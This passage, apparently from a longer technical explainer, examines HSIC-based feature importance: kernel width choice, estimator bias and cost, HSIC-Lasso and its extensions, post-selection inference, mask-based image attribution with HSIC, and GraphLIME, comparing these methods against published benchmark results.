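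Normalising can change the ranking of inputs, since HSIC(X_j, X_j) differs between them. Suppose a second input Z equals Y with probability 0.6 and is otherwise drawn independently from Y's distribution. If Z and Y use the same kernel, their normalised HSIC is 0.6² = 0.36, whatever that kernel is. At kernel width 1, Z ranks below X on plain HSIC (0.0110 against 0.0138) but above it on normalised HSIC (0.36 against 0.264).

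The example also shows that neither version measures how well an input predicts the output. X predicts Y perfectly, while the best guess from Z is wrong 18% of the time, yet Z has the higher normalised score. HSIC gives higher scores to relations that are smooth at the scale of the kernel, and the X² relation assigns the same output to two distant inputs.

### Choosing the width

The same two inputs change places when the width changes:

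| Kernel width σ | HSIC, X | HSIC, Z | Normalised, X | Normalised, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.0138 | 0.0110 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.00005 | 0.00021 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

X ranks first on both versions at width 0.5 and last on both at width 3. The Gaussian kernel is nearly a parabola over distances much smaller than its width, and centring a parabolic kernel leaves a linear one. Alvarez proves that normalised HSIC approaches its linear-kernel value as the width grows. For a single input and output, that value is the squared correlation, which is 0 for X and 0.36 for Z.

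Very small widths cause a different problem with continuous data, where no two values coincide. Each example then resembles only itself, and both Gram matrices approach the identity matrix. Schrab shows that the estimate approaches 1/n − 1/n² regardless of how strong the dependence is. All inputs therefore receive the same score, and normalised HSIC approaches 1 for all of them. So a characteristic kernel guarantees that the true HSIC of dependent variables is positive, but not that it is large enough to detect.

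A common rule sets σ to the median distance between pairs of examples, which adapts it to each variable's units and spread. The rule fails for a binary variable if one value is clearly more common than the other, because more than half of all pairs are then identical and the median distance is zero. It can also fail when a single kernel covers many inputs. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (Larsen and Alexanderian, 2026) reports this failure with 50 inputs.

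*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses HSIC to check whether a model has forgotten chosen training data. Its results depended strongly on the kernel width σ, and setting σ to the square root of the number of dimensions generally worked well. For a single standardised input, this rule gives σ = 1, but the experiment does not show that this is the best width for ranking inputs. It is more cautious to compute the ranking at several widths and see whether the order changes.

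Published widths are not always comparable. Schrab writes the Gaussian kernel without the factor 2, as exp(−(x − x′)²/λ²). With λ = 1, the X² example has an HSIC of 0.048 instead of 0.0138. Schrab, like Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues, also calls the square root of the quantity defined here HSIC.

### Bias, error and cost

The standard estimate is too high on average when the variables are independent, because every example is perfectly similar to itself in both matrices. For ten values of X and ten of Y drawn independently from the distributions in the worked example, the true HSIC is zero, but the estimate averages 0.0058, more than a third of the value for Y = X². With 1,000 examples, the average falls to 0.00006.

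This bias can distort a ranking if the inputs are of different kinds. Take a kernel that equals 1 for identical categories and 0 otherwise. A column of 100 equally common categories, all unrelated to the output, then has about twice the bias of a coin toss. Song and colleagues remove the bias by setting the diagonals of K and L to zero, which gives matrices K̄ and L̄, and adjusting the remaining terms:

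[tr(K̄L̄) + (1ᵀK̄1)(1ᵀL̄1)/((n−1)(n−2)) − 2·(1ᵀK̄L̄1)/(n−2)] / (n(n−3))

This version can be negative, so a slightly negative score is not a concern. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) provides a significance test for deciding whether a positive score could be due to chance.

The unbiased estimate still has sampling error, on which Song and colleagues prove a bound. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.49, but actual errors are usually much smaller. They shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as much data. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues prove that no estimator can have a faster worst-case rate.

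Computing HSIC takes more time and memory as the dataset grows, because the number of pairs grows with n². For 10,000 examples, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, or 800 megabytes in standard double precision, and every input needs its own matrix. Larsen and Alexanderian use an algorithm that processes one column at a time, which saves memory but still makes every comparison. Faster estimators use only some of the pairs or approximate the kernel, and Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues note that several of these keep the 1/√n rate. For a trained network, the computation needed for gradients grows only in proportion to n.

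### Categories, units and signs

HSIC doesn't require a model, and any model used doesn't have to be differentiable. A step function has a mean squared derivative of zero, but its output still depends on its input, so HSIC with Gaussian kernels is positive.

HSIC can also handle categorical variables, given a suitable kernel. *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2012), which introduced HSIC-Lasso, uses a kernel for class labels that equals 1/n_y for two examples of the same class y and 0 otherwise, where n_y is the number of examples in the class. Dividing by n_y prevents a large class from dominating the kernel matrix. Yamada and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel on the class numbers tended to perform poorly. That kernel treats class 1 as more similar to class 2 than to class 3, even if the numbering is arbitrary.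 Song and colleagues note that kernels also exist for strings and graphs, and Da Veiga extends the method to outputs that are whole curves or maps.

HSIC with Gaussian kernels depends only on the distances between values, so shifting a variable or reversing its sign does not change it. Changing the units also has no effect if the kernel width is rescaled to match, as it is under the median rule. But replacing income with its logarithm changes the score, because it changes which incomes count as close. Mutual information, another measure of dependence, is unaffected by such transformations. Da Veiga considers this an advantage, although mutual information is harder to estimate because it involves probability densities.

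HSIC is also symmetric, so swapping the input and the output gives the same value. Unlike the mean derivative of a trained network, it is never negative, so its sign can't indicate the direction of a relationship. A high score for temperature shows that temperature and rentals are related, but not whether people rent more or fewer bicycles on warm days.

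## HSIC-Lasso: sparse regression on one kernel matrix per feature

An HSIC ranking scores each input separately, so two nearly identical relevant inputs both rank near the top. HSIC-Lasso scores all the inputs together by adapting the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

### From the Lasso to kernel matrices

With n examples and d features, the ordinary Lasso chooses coefficients α_1, …, α_d that minimise

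½ Σ_i (y_i − Σ_k α_k x_ik)² + λ Σ_k |α_k|

The Lasso minimizes the squared prediction error plus an ℓ1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A feature gets a non-zero coefficient only if moving its coefficient slightly away from zero reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty, so weakly related features drop out. But the model is linear, so it can miss nonlinear relationships. If Y = X² and X is symmetric around zero, the Lasso gives X a coefficient of zero.

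Kernels can capture such relations, but the result depends on what they compare. An earlier nonlinear Lasso compared whole examples and had one coefficient per example. As Yamada and colleagues point out, it produces a short list of examples and cannot select features. HSIC-Lasso instead applies a kernel to each feature separately, which gives one Gram matrix and one coefficient per feature. It minimises

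½ ‖L̄ − Σ_k α_k K̄⁽ᵏ⁾‖² + λ Σ_k α_k, with every α_k ≥ 0

L̄ is the centred Gram matrix of the outputs, K̄⁽ᵏ⁾ is the centred Gram matrix of feature k, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Each data point in this regression is a pair of examples. In the bicycle data, the regression would predict how similar two days' rentals are from how similar the days are in temperature, wind speed and other features. The problem is an ordinary Lasso with n² rows and d columns, except that no coefficient can be negative. A negative coefficient for temperature would mean that days with more similar temperatures are predicted to have less similar rentals. Yamada and colleagues rule this out as too hard to interpret.

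### Relevance and redundancy

Multiplying out the square turns each sum of products into an HSIC estimate. Apart from a factor of n², which only rescales λ, the objective becomes

½ HSIC(Y, Y) − Σ_k α_k HSIC(X_k, Y) + ½ Σ_k Σ_l α_k α_l HSIC(X_k, X_l) + λ Σ_k α_k

The first term is constant, so it doesn't affect the solution. The second favours relevant features by lowering the objective for those that depend strongly on the output. The third penalises redundancy by raising the objective when two features that depend on each other both have large coefficients. It also includes each feature's dependence on itself, which stops any coefficient from growing without limit.

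At the minimum, every selected feature satisfies

HSIC(X_k, Y) − Σ_l α_l HSIC(X_k, X_l) = λ

and for every other feature the left-hand side is at most λ. Naylor, Poignard and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection*, draw a useful consequence from this condition. Since neither the coefficients nor the HSIC estimates are negative, a selected feature must have an HSIC of at least λ with the output. The redundancy term can therefore remove features that marginal dependence would select, but it cannot add any. An input that matters only in combination with another, like either switch on the staircase, stays out.

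The HSIC-Lasso objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Its first term squares the size of a difference that is linear in the coefficients, which makes the term convex. Adding the penalty and requiring the coefficients to be non-negative keep the problem convex. An older method, mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance), makes a similar trade-off using mutual information, but it usually adds features one at a time and may never undo a poor early choice. The guarantee for HSIC-Lasso applies only to its own objective, and another set of features may still give better predictions.

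### Why a coefficient is not an effect size

The earlier example, in which Y = X² and Z is a noisy copy of Y, illustrates how the coefficients behave. At kernel width 1, X has the higher HSIC with Y (0.0138 against 0.0110), and the HSIC between X and Z is 0.0050. Solving the problem with these true values gives:

| λ | α for X | α for Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.012 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.182 |
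| 0 | 0.136 | 0.338 |

X enters the model first because it has the higher HSIC with Y, but Z's coefficient becomes the larger one once λ falls below about 0.0093. Z's centred kernel matrix has smaller entries, so it needs a larger coefficient to reproduce the same amount of similarity in Y, just as a distance in kilometres needs a larger regression coefficient than one in metres. The ranking therefore depends on λ, even with unlimited data.

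The coefficient α_k is a weight on similarities, so it does not show how much Y changes when X_k changes, or in which direction. It also depends on the kernel widths and on which other features are in the data. In the example, Z can have the larger coefficient even though X alone determines Y.

The software package *pyHSICLasso* divides each feature's score by the largest score, so the top feature always scores 1.000, even if every feature is only weakly related to the output. In the package's sample output, the top two features have raw coefficients of 0.097 and 0.052, which it prints as 1.000 and 0.537.

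### The algorithm step by step

1. Divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that one kernel width suits them all.
2. Choose the kernels. Yamada and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for every feature. For a numerical output they also use a Gaussian kernel, and for class labels they use the kernel described earlier, called the delta kernel, which is zero unless two examples share a class.
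3. Compute one Gram matrix per feature and one for the output, and centre them all.
4. Solve for α, with λ adjusted until roughly the desired number of coefficients are non-zero.
5. Rank the selected features by α.

Features with a coefficient of zero all tie for last place, so HSIC-Lasso ranks only the selected features. Yamada and colleagues found that changing the input kernel's width to 0.5 or 1.5 made little difference to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the selected features. This does not show that the ranking is stable, because a classifier can be equally accurate when the same features are ranked in a different order or replaced by close substitutes.

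### The original experiments

Yamada and colleagues first tested whether HSIC-Lasso could find the relevant features in simulated data. All inputs were independent standard normal variables, and E was standard normal noise:

- **Additive, 256 features:** Y = −2·sin(2·X_1) + X_2² + X_3 + exp(−X_4) + E
- **Non-additive, 1,000 features:** Y = X_1·exp(2·X_2) + X_3² + E

Each test was run 30 times at several sample sizes. Every method was given the number of relevant features and scored on how many of them it found. HSIC-Lasso selected good features on both the additive and the non-additive data. The main competing method, SpAM, is a sparse additive model that predicts the output with a sum of curves, one per feature. It did very well on the additive data but poorly on the non-additive data.

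The non-additive problem sounds like a hard test for a method based on marginal dependence, because X_1 and X_2 interact. But each relevant input also changes the distribution of Y when considered alone:

- **X_1 shifts the mean.** The average of exp(2·X_2) is about 7.4, so the average of Y rises by 7.4 for each unit of X_1.
- **X_2 changes only the spread.** The average of Y is 1 whatever the value of X_2, because X_1 averages zero. But the standard deviation of Y is about 1.7 at X_2 = −1 and 7.6 at X_2 = 1.
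- **X_3 shifts the mean along a U-shaped curve.** Its correlation with Y is zero, but the average of Y rises as X_3 moves away from zero in either direction.

HSIC with Gaussian kernels can detect all three patterns. An additive model of the average cannot detect X_2, which helps explain SpAM's poor result. The experiment therefore shows that HSIC-Lasso can handle some interactions, but not those in which Y is independent of each input taken alone. It also weights all three inputs equally, although X_3 contributes less than 0.1% of the variance of Y, so success at finding relevant features is not evidence that the coefficients rank them by influence.

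The researchers then used four image datasets and two gene activity datasets, each with 2,400 to 11,340 features but only 100 to 210 examples. In each of 100 runs, they selected 50 features using a random 80% of the examples, trained a kernel classifier on those features, and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. The table compares HSIC-Lasso with mRMR and with forward selection, which adds one feature at a time to maximise the HSIC between the selected set and the labels.

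| Dataset | Accuracy: HSIC-Lasso | mRMR | Forward HSIC | Redundancy: HSIC-Lasso | mRMR | Forward HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR10P (images) | 0.848 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.196 | 0.268 | 0.350 |
| PIE10P (images) | 0.971 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.135 | 0.225 | 0.285 |
| PIX10P (images) | 0.964 | 0.769 | 0.920 | 0.177 | 0.200 | 0.348 |
| ORL10P (images) | 0.938 | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.192 | 0.294 | 0.225 |
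| TOX (genes) | 0.781 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.382 | 0.386 | 0.396 |
| CLL-SUB (genes) | 0.768 | 0.640 | 0.732 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.352 |

The redundancy rate is half the average absolute correlation between pairs of selected features, so the 0.196 for AR10P corresponds to an average absolute correlation of about 0.39. HSIC-Lasso was more accurate than both rivals on all six datasets, but its advantage in redundancy nearly disappeared on the gene data. On TOX, a method that minimises the same objective without the ℓ1 penalty was more accurate than HSIC-Lasso, at 0.804.

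These results date from the early 2010s and measure how useful a set of 50 features is to one kind of classifier. HSIC-Lasso is a filter method, meaning it selects features without training a predictor. According to *Feature Selection*, a set of lecture slides from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, the features a filter selects may not be the best ones for the model trained afterwards.

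### Scaling to more examples and features

Storing every kernel matrix takes d·n² numbers. With 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, that is 80 gigabytes in double precision. Yamada and colleagues reduced the memory needed by storing a table of 4,096 Gaussian kernel values, along with the row means and overall mean of each matrix, and looking up entries when needed. This takes about 80 megabytes in the same example but still requires a lot of computation.

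Yamada, Saha and colleagues (2014), in *N³LARS*, changed the way the problem is solved. Their algorithm is based on least-angle regression:

1. Set all coefficients to zero and find the feature with the highest dependence on the output.
2. Raise its coefficient. This lowers its remaining score, which is its relevance minus its redundancy with the features selected so far.
3. When another feature's remaining score draws level, add that feature and adjust the coefficients so that the scores of all selected features fall together.
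4. Repeat until there are m features.

The user chooses m directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. The algorithm also needs only the dependence between each feature and the selected ones. Selecting 50 features out of 10,000 requires about 500,000 of these values, compared with 50 million for all pairs.

N³LARS also replaces HSIC with normalised HSIC, which can change the ranking. In the example with X and Z, normalising puts Z first at every λ low enough to select anything. If the features are independent of one another, there is no redundancy between them, so each coefficient is the feature's normalised HSIC with Y minus λ, or zero if that is negative. The selected features are then ranked by normalised HSIC. With plain HSIC, the coefficient for independent features is (HSIC(X_k, Y) − λ) / HSIC(X_k, X_k), so the order can differ from a ranking by HSIC alone.

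To reduce computation and memory for large n, N³LARS uses the Nyström approximation, which compares each example with b reference points instead of with every other example. A small b is often enough because each kernel matrix describes only one feature. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data*, ran a version called LAND on a computer cluster. They used it to select features for distinguishing enzymes from other proteins, with 1,062,420 features and 13,794 training examples. Full kernel matrices would have taken about 1.5 petabytes, and ten reference points reduced this to about one terabyte. Selecting 100 features took three hours, roughly twice as long as ranking by normalised HSIC alone. A classifier trained on the selected features was slightly less accurate than one trained on all the features, which took about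 18 days to train.

Normalising does not always help. When Yamada and colleagues predicted the activity of one rat gene from 31,098 others, LAND had a slightly larger error than the original HSIC-Lasso. Switching LAND back to plain HSIC removed the difference.

Block HSIC-Lasso, which Climente-González and co-workers introduced in 2019, divides the examples into blocks and compares only those within the same block. With 1,000 examples in blocks of 10, this requires computing 10,000 similarities per feature instead of a million. The estimate is noisier because it ignores every pair of examples from different blocks.

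### Testing whether the selected features matter

HSIC-Lasso usually selects some features even from pure noise if λ is low enough. Testing these features in the usual way on the same data is misleading, because the method selected them for their high scores in that data. If 100 features are independent of the output and of each other, the highest-scoring one is significant at the 5% level more than 99% of the time.

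Freidling, Poignard and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference with HSIC-Lasso*, correct for this by asking how unusual a score is among scores high enough for selection. The method has four steps:

1. Split the data. Use the first part to choose λ and, if there are too many features, to discard those with the lowest HSIC.
2. On the second part, estimate each remaining feature's HSIC with the output, using an estimator whose errors are approximately normal. The standard estimator doesn't qualify, since its errors are not normal when the variables are independent. Averaging unbiased estimates over small blocks solves this.
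3. Run HSIC-Lasso. The condition for selecting a given feature is a set of linear inequalities in these HSIC estimates. For a single feature, it says that the estimate must exceed λ plus the feature's redundancy with the others.
4. Compute the p-value from a normal distribution cut off at that threshold.

Suppose a feature is selected only if its estimate is at least 2 standard errors above zero, and one feature's estimate is 2.1 standard errors above zero. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.018. But among independent features that pass the threshold, about 79% score 2.1 or higher, so the corrected p-value is 0.79. An estimate 3.5 standard errors above zero would still be significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.01.

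In simulations with 50 features, ten of them relevant, the corrected test flagged irrelevant features at close to the intended 5% rate, even with only 400 examples. A test built on the ordinary Lasso was better at detecting weak effects when the true relation was linear. The researchers report that this linear test had no power when the effect of X_1 was proportional to X_1 − X_1³. This is surprising because that expression has a correlation of −0.63 with a standard normal X_1, which a two-sided linear test should be able to detect.

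The procedure can test a feature's HSIC target, which is its marginal dependence on the output, or its partial target, which adjusts for the other selected features. The partial target is the feature's coefficient in an unpenalized regression on all the selected features. Freidling and colleagues tested both targets on data from 1,078 blood cells of ten types, with activity measurements for 26,593 genes. HSIC-Lasso selected 13 genes, including CD14, a traditional marker of monocytes, a type of white blood cell. All 13 had significant HSIC targets, but only nine had significant partial targets. The genes FTL and ACTB had partial p-values above 0.96, which the researchers take as a sign that other selected genes already carry most of their information.

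A significant partial target does not prove conditional dependence. In the bottom row of the table for X and Z, where both are selected, Z has a partial target of 0.338, although it adds no information about Y once X is known. This happens because the adjustment removes only the part of Z's kernel matrix that a multiple of X's kernel matrix can reproduce.

### Theory and extensions

Researchers were using HSIC-Lasso before it had a statistical theory. Naylor and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, its coefficients approach those that minimise the same objective with the true HSIC values. The proof requires the sample to grow faster than the square of the number of features. The theorem therefore has little bearing on data with far more features than examples, where researchers most often use the method.

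The Lasso penalty also makes it hard to identify all the irrelevant features. As the sample grows, λ has to shrink quickly enough to avoid biasing the coefficients of relevant features, but slowly enough to keep those of irrelevant features at zero. Naylor and colleagues show that, in their argument, λ cannot meet both requirements with the Lasso penalty but can with the SCAD and MCP penalties. These two grow at rate λ near zero and stop growing once a coefficient is large. Poignard and Yamada (2020) had earlier proved a related result for HSIC regression with sparse penalties in *Sparse Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion Regression*. Koyama, Kiritoshi and colleagues (2022) took a Bayesian approach to the same problem in *Effective Nonlinear Feature Selection Method Based on HSIC Lasso*, and in some settings their version gave non-zero scores only to the relevant features.

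Naylor and colleagues also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. They create a knockoff of each feature, an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no direct link to the output. A feature is selected only if its coefficient exceeds its knockoff's by a wide enough margin. In one simulation with 500 examples, the output depended on ten of 5,000 features. A version with the MCP penalty and a different dependence measure found 58% of the ten on average, while block HSIC-Lasso found 20%. About 32% of the features each method selected were irrelevant.

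The knockoff method did less well on real data, where HSIC-Lasso gave more accurate classifiers on six of eight datasets, though it selected about three times as many features. Knockoffs can also be too strict to be useful. Naylor and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar procedure selected no features in up to 80% of runs, even when it allowed a false discovery rate of 30%.

*Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) uses a simpler score without HSIC-Lasso's redundancy term. The score is the HSIC between a feature and the output minus the HSIC between the feature's knockoff and the output. Changing one person's record can alter it by at most a constant divided by the sample size n, so a small amount of random noise is enough to protect individuals when the sample is large.

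*Optimal minimization of an unknown function in a nonparametric multivariate regression model* (2026) lists HSIC-Lasso among the main methods for selecting variables in nonlinear problems, but newer ways of using HSIC can do better. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) computes the HSIC between all the features jointly and the target, then divides it among the features with Shapley values. When the researchers trained a Gaussian process, a kernel-based predictor, on the top 20% of features from each method, the Shapley ranking beat HSIC-Lasso on five of seven datasets, tied on one and lost on one.

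Choosing the set of features with the highest joint HSIC can also leave out features that are critical for predicting the output, as Liu and Ruan (2024) show with constructed examples in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*. Their result concerns maximising HSIC over whole sets, which is the aim of forward selection, so it does not carry over directly to HSIC-Lasso's penalised regression.

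## Scores that mix the two: dependence of the network's output, and derivatives learned from data

Input gradients measure slope in a network, and HSIC-Lasso run on labels measures dependence in data. The other two cells of the two-by-two table hold less familiar methods. Some apply HSIC or HSIC-Lasso to a network's predictions. Others learn slopes from labelled data without differentiating a predictor.

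### Hiding parts of an image at random

HSIC needs a sample, and a single photograph is only one example. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, get around this by making many damaged copies of the photograph:

1. Divide the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches.
2. For each patch, toss a fair coin to decide whether to leave it visible or paint it black. The 49 results form a mask (M_1, …, M_49), where M_i is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is black.
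3. Run the network on the masked photograph and record its score for the class of interest.
4. Repeat with many masks. The fast version of the method uses 764 and the more accurate version 1,536.
5. For each patch, compute the HSIC between M_i and the recorded scores.
6. Enlarge the 7 × 7 grid of HSIC values into a smooth heatmap.

Because the sample consists of copies of one photograph, the result is an instance-level score.

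The output kernel is Gaussian. The mask kernel, once centred, equals ½ if two masks both show or both hide the patch, and −½ otherwise. With this mask kernel, HSIC is one eighth of the squared distance between the distribution of the network's scores when the patch is visible and the distribution when it is hidden. If the output kernel were linear, HSIC would depend only on the average scores, and a patch that raises the average from 0.3 to 0.7 would have an HSIC of 0.4²/8 = 0.02.

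This form also shows how the method differs from RISE, an earlier method that uses random masks. RISE gives each pixel the average score over the masks that leave it visible, so a patch that lowers the score ranks near the bottom. HSIC has no sign, so with a linear output kernel, a patch that lowers the average score by 0.4 ties with one that raises it by 0.4. With the Gaussian kernel, HSIC can also detect a patch that makes the scores more variable without changing their average.

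### Why independent masks matter

Boats in photographs are usually on water, so across a collection of photographs, the presence of water would help predict a network's score for "boat" even if the network used only the hull. The masks break this link because they hide the hull and the water independently. If the network doesn't use the water, the true HSIC of the water patches is zero.

The mortality model that left out body mass index shows the same contrast. The HSIC between body mass index and the model's predictions is positive over the survey records, but it would be zero if someone assigned each person a random body mass index. So in the cell for dependence on f(X), HSIC measures association when the inputs come from the data and the effect of interventions on the network when the inputs are drawn independently.

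*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes such methods as input-output experiments. It describes them as closer to faithful explanations than pure gradients are, because they record what the model does when evidence is kept or removed.

However, about 95% of masks hide between 18 and 31 of the 49 patches. The scores therefore measure how the network responds to photographs with about half their patches blacked out, while a gradient measures its response to tiny changes in the complete photograph.

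A patch's HSIC under random masks can be very different from the effect of hiding it in the complete photograph. Suppose one network recognises a dog if any one of five patches is visible, and another needs all five. Blackening one of these patches in the complete photograph has no effect on the first network but stops the second from recognising the dog. Under random masks, a patch changes the first network's answer only when the other four are all hidden, and the second's only when they are all visible. Each case has a probability of 1/16, so with equal kernel widths the patches get the same HSIC in both networks.

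### Fidelity and speed on ImageNet

Novello and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using four networks. Their two main measures of fidelity, deletion and insertion, are averages of the network's score as pixels are removed or added, most important first. Deletion starts from the full photograph and blackens pixels, so a low average is good. Insertion starts from a black image and reveals pixels, so a high average is good. The table gives results for two of the networks. Saliency is the size of the raw gradient, and the times are for ResNet50.

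| Method | Deletion: ResNet50 | EfficientNet | Insertion: ResNet50 | EfficientNet | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.158 | 0.091 | 0.357 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.386 | 0.248 | 1.02 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.554 | 0.439 | 8.43 |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.470 | 0.357 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.481 | 0.366 | 1.67 |

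HSIC had the best deletion score on ResNet50, but both gradient methods had better deletion scores than HSIC on EfficientNet. RISE had the best insertion scores on all four networks. A third measure was the correlation between the importance of random sets of pixels and the drop in score when those pixels turn black. It differed little between methods. On ResNet50 it was 0.192 for saliency, 0.187 for the more accurate HSIC version and 0.182 for RISE, with error margins of about 0.03.

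The researchers attribute RISE's better insertion scores to its more diffuse heatmaps, which reveal secondary evidence early. When they coarsened HSIC's maps from a 10 × 10 to a 6 × 6 grid on MobileNetV2, insertion improved from 0.340 to 0.402, while deletion worsened from 0.090 to 0.097. HSIC scores also lack a sign, which may contribute to the gap because a distracting patch can rank highly and be revealed early.

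A more basic problem with using these measures to compare HSIC with gradients is that HSIC's masks and both main measures replace pixels with the same black baseline. HSIC is therefore evaluated with the same kind of experiment used to compute its scores. *LibraGrad* (2024) leaves such methods out of its comparisons because they can be seen as directly optimising the measures used to judge them. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) raises the same possibility.

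They also found that the gradients scored poorly partly because some layers that shrink the image inside a network add fine checkerboard noise to the gradient. Filtering out this noise raised SmoothGrad's fidelity, measured as insertion minus deletion, from 0.23 to 0.37 on a ResNet50. HSIC scored 0.33 and RISE 0.41. The researchers chose the filter to maximise this same measure, though on separate images. At least part of the gap therefore comes from noise in the gradients, and that part is little evidence of whether slope or dependence is the better notion of importance.

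Results on newer models are mixed. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 5,000 correctly classified photographs per model. On ImageBind, a large model that handles images, sound and text, integrated gradients beat HSIC on both deletion (0.141 against 0.188) and insertion (0.558 against 0.441). In one photograph, a watermark drew the HSIC heatmap away from the chameleon the model had recognised. On an ordinary ResNet-101, integrated gradients again had the better deletion score, but HSIC had a much higher insertion score (0.445 against 0.148).

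The claim that HSIC is up to eight times faster than earlier black-box methods, which need no access to a network's internals, is based on the comparison with RISE in the table. HSIC was faster there because it used fewer masks. When Chen and colleagues gave both methods 500 masks on ResNet-101, HSIC took 0.90 seconds and RISE 0.84. Novello and colleagues justify using fewer masks by comparing each method's ranking of patches with its ranking after 13,000 masks. HSIC came close to its final ranking after far fewer masks than RISE or a method based on Sobol indices. In theory, estimating Sobol indices for 49 patches takes 51 times as many runs of the network as estimating HSIC to the same order of error.

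The speed advantage over gradient methods is less certain. The fast version was slightly faster than integrated gradients in the original test, but Muzellec and colleagues measured 456 seconds per 100 images for HSIC, 626 for RISE, 43 for integrated gradients and less than one for plain saliency.

HSIC and RISE tend to agree on the most important region. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used RISE heatmaps to score how well people could locate the evidence behind a model's decision, then repeated the analysis with HSIC. The HSIC maps peaked in areas that RISE also scored highly. Yet the two methods' rankings of six models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.714, which could be due to chance with so few models. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) similarly found, from visual inspection of thousands of heatmaps, that gradient methods resembled one another, as did methods that hide parts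 of the image.

A method that needs only inputs and outputs can also explain systems whose output is more complicated than a class score. Novello and colleagues applied theirs to YOLOv4, which draws boxes around objects and labels them. In one photograph, YOLOv4 labelled a zebra as a cat, and their method's heatmap highlighted a real cat in the bottom right corner. RISE and another black-box method did not reveal this explanation, even with different grid sizes.

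### GraphLIME: HSIC-Lasso on a network's predictions

HSIC-Lasso can also explain a network if the network's predictions replace the labels. *GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) does this for graph neural networks, which combine each item's features with those of the items linked to it. One of its datasets, Cora, contains 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. The features record which of 1,433 words each paper contains, and the network predicts the paper's topic.

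To explain the prediction for one paper, GraphLIME collects all papers within two links of it and records the network's predicted probabilities for them. It then runs HSIC-Lasso with the words as features and the probabilities as the output, using Gaussian kernels and normalised HSIC. The words with the largest coefficients form the explanation. Since a paper in Cora has four links on average, the regression usually has far fewer examples than features.

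GraphLIME measures local association because it uses real papers, in which words occur together, without changing the network's input. If "neural" and "backpropagation" appear in the same neighbouring papers, GraphLIME may select "backpropagation" even if the network uses only "neural". HSIC attribution would avoid this mistake because it varies its inputs independently. However, GraphLIME evaluates the network only on real papers, so it avoids the unrealistic word combinations that independent variation can produce.

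The researchers compared GraphLIME with LIME, which fits its linear model to altered inputs, and with GNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of links and features that carries most of the information about a prediction. In one test, they added ten meaningless features to the data and retrained the networks. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer rarely selected any of these features, while LIME typically selected one to four.

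Another test measured whether explanations help people decide when to trust a prediction. The researchers marked a random 30% of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Simulated users then judged each prediction from its explanation. The table gives the ranges of F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) across two networks, two datasets and explanations of 10 to 25 features.

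| Method | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 91.2–96.2 |
| LIME | 70.3–91.3 |
| GNNExplainer | 61.7–79.5 |
| Random features | 14.6–40.4 |

Only the comparison with LIME is fair, because the other methods were tested with a different rule. For GraphLIME and LIME, the simulated user rejected a prediction if removing the untrustworthy features from the explanation changed the output of a simple approximating model. For the other methods, the user rejected a prediction if its explanation contained even one untrustworthy feature. Ten features chosen at random include at least one 97% of the time, so this rule rejects nearly every prediction. GraphLIME differs from LIME both in using real neighbours and in replacing linear regression with HSIC-Lasso, so it is unclear which change accounts for its improvement over LIME.

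Huang and colleagues did not test any gradient method, so their results don't show whether HSIC-Lasso explains these networks better than a gradient would. They argue that gradients work poorly on discrete inputs such as the table of links in a graph, but GraphLIME explains features, and those in Pubmed, their second dataset, are continuous word weights.

Later versions of GraphLIME use interventions again. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) extends the method from features to the nodes of the graph. According to *QGraphLIME* (2025), which adapts the approach to quantum graph networks, this extension runs HSIC-Lasso on the network's predictions for many altered copies of the graph.

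### The Sobolev independence criterion: slopes of a critic

The remaining cell concerns slopes for the target Y. One way to estimate them is to train a network to predict Y and differentiate the network's output, but this usually measures only how the average of Y changes. If an input affects only how widely Y varies, the average has zero slope even though the input is informative about Y.

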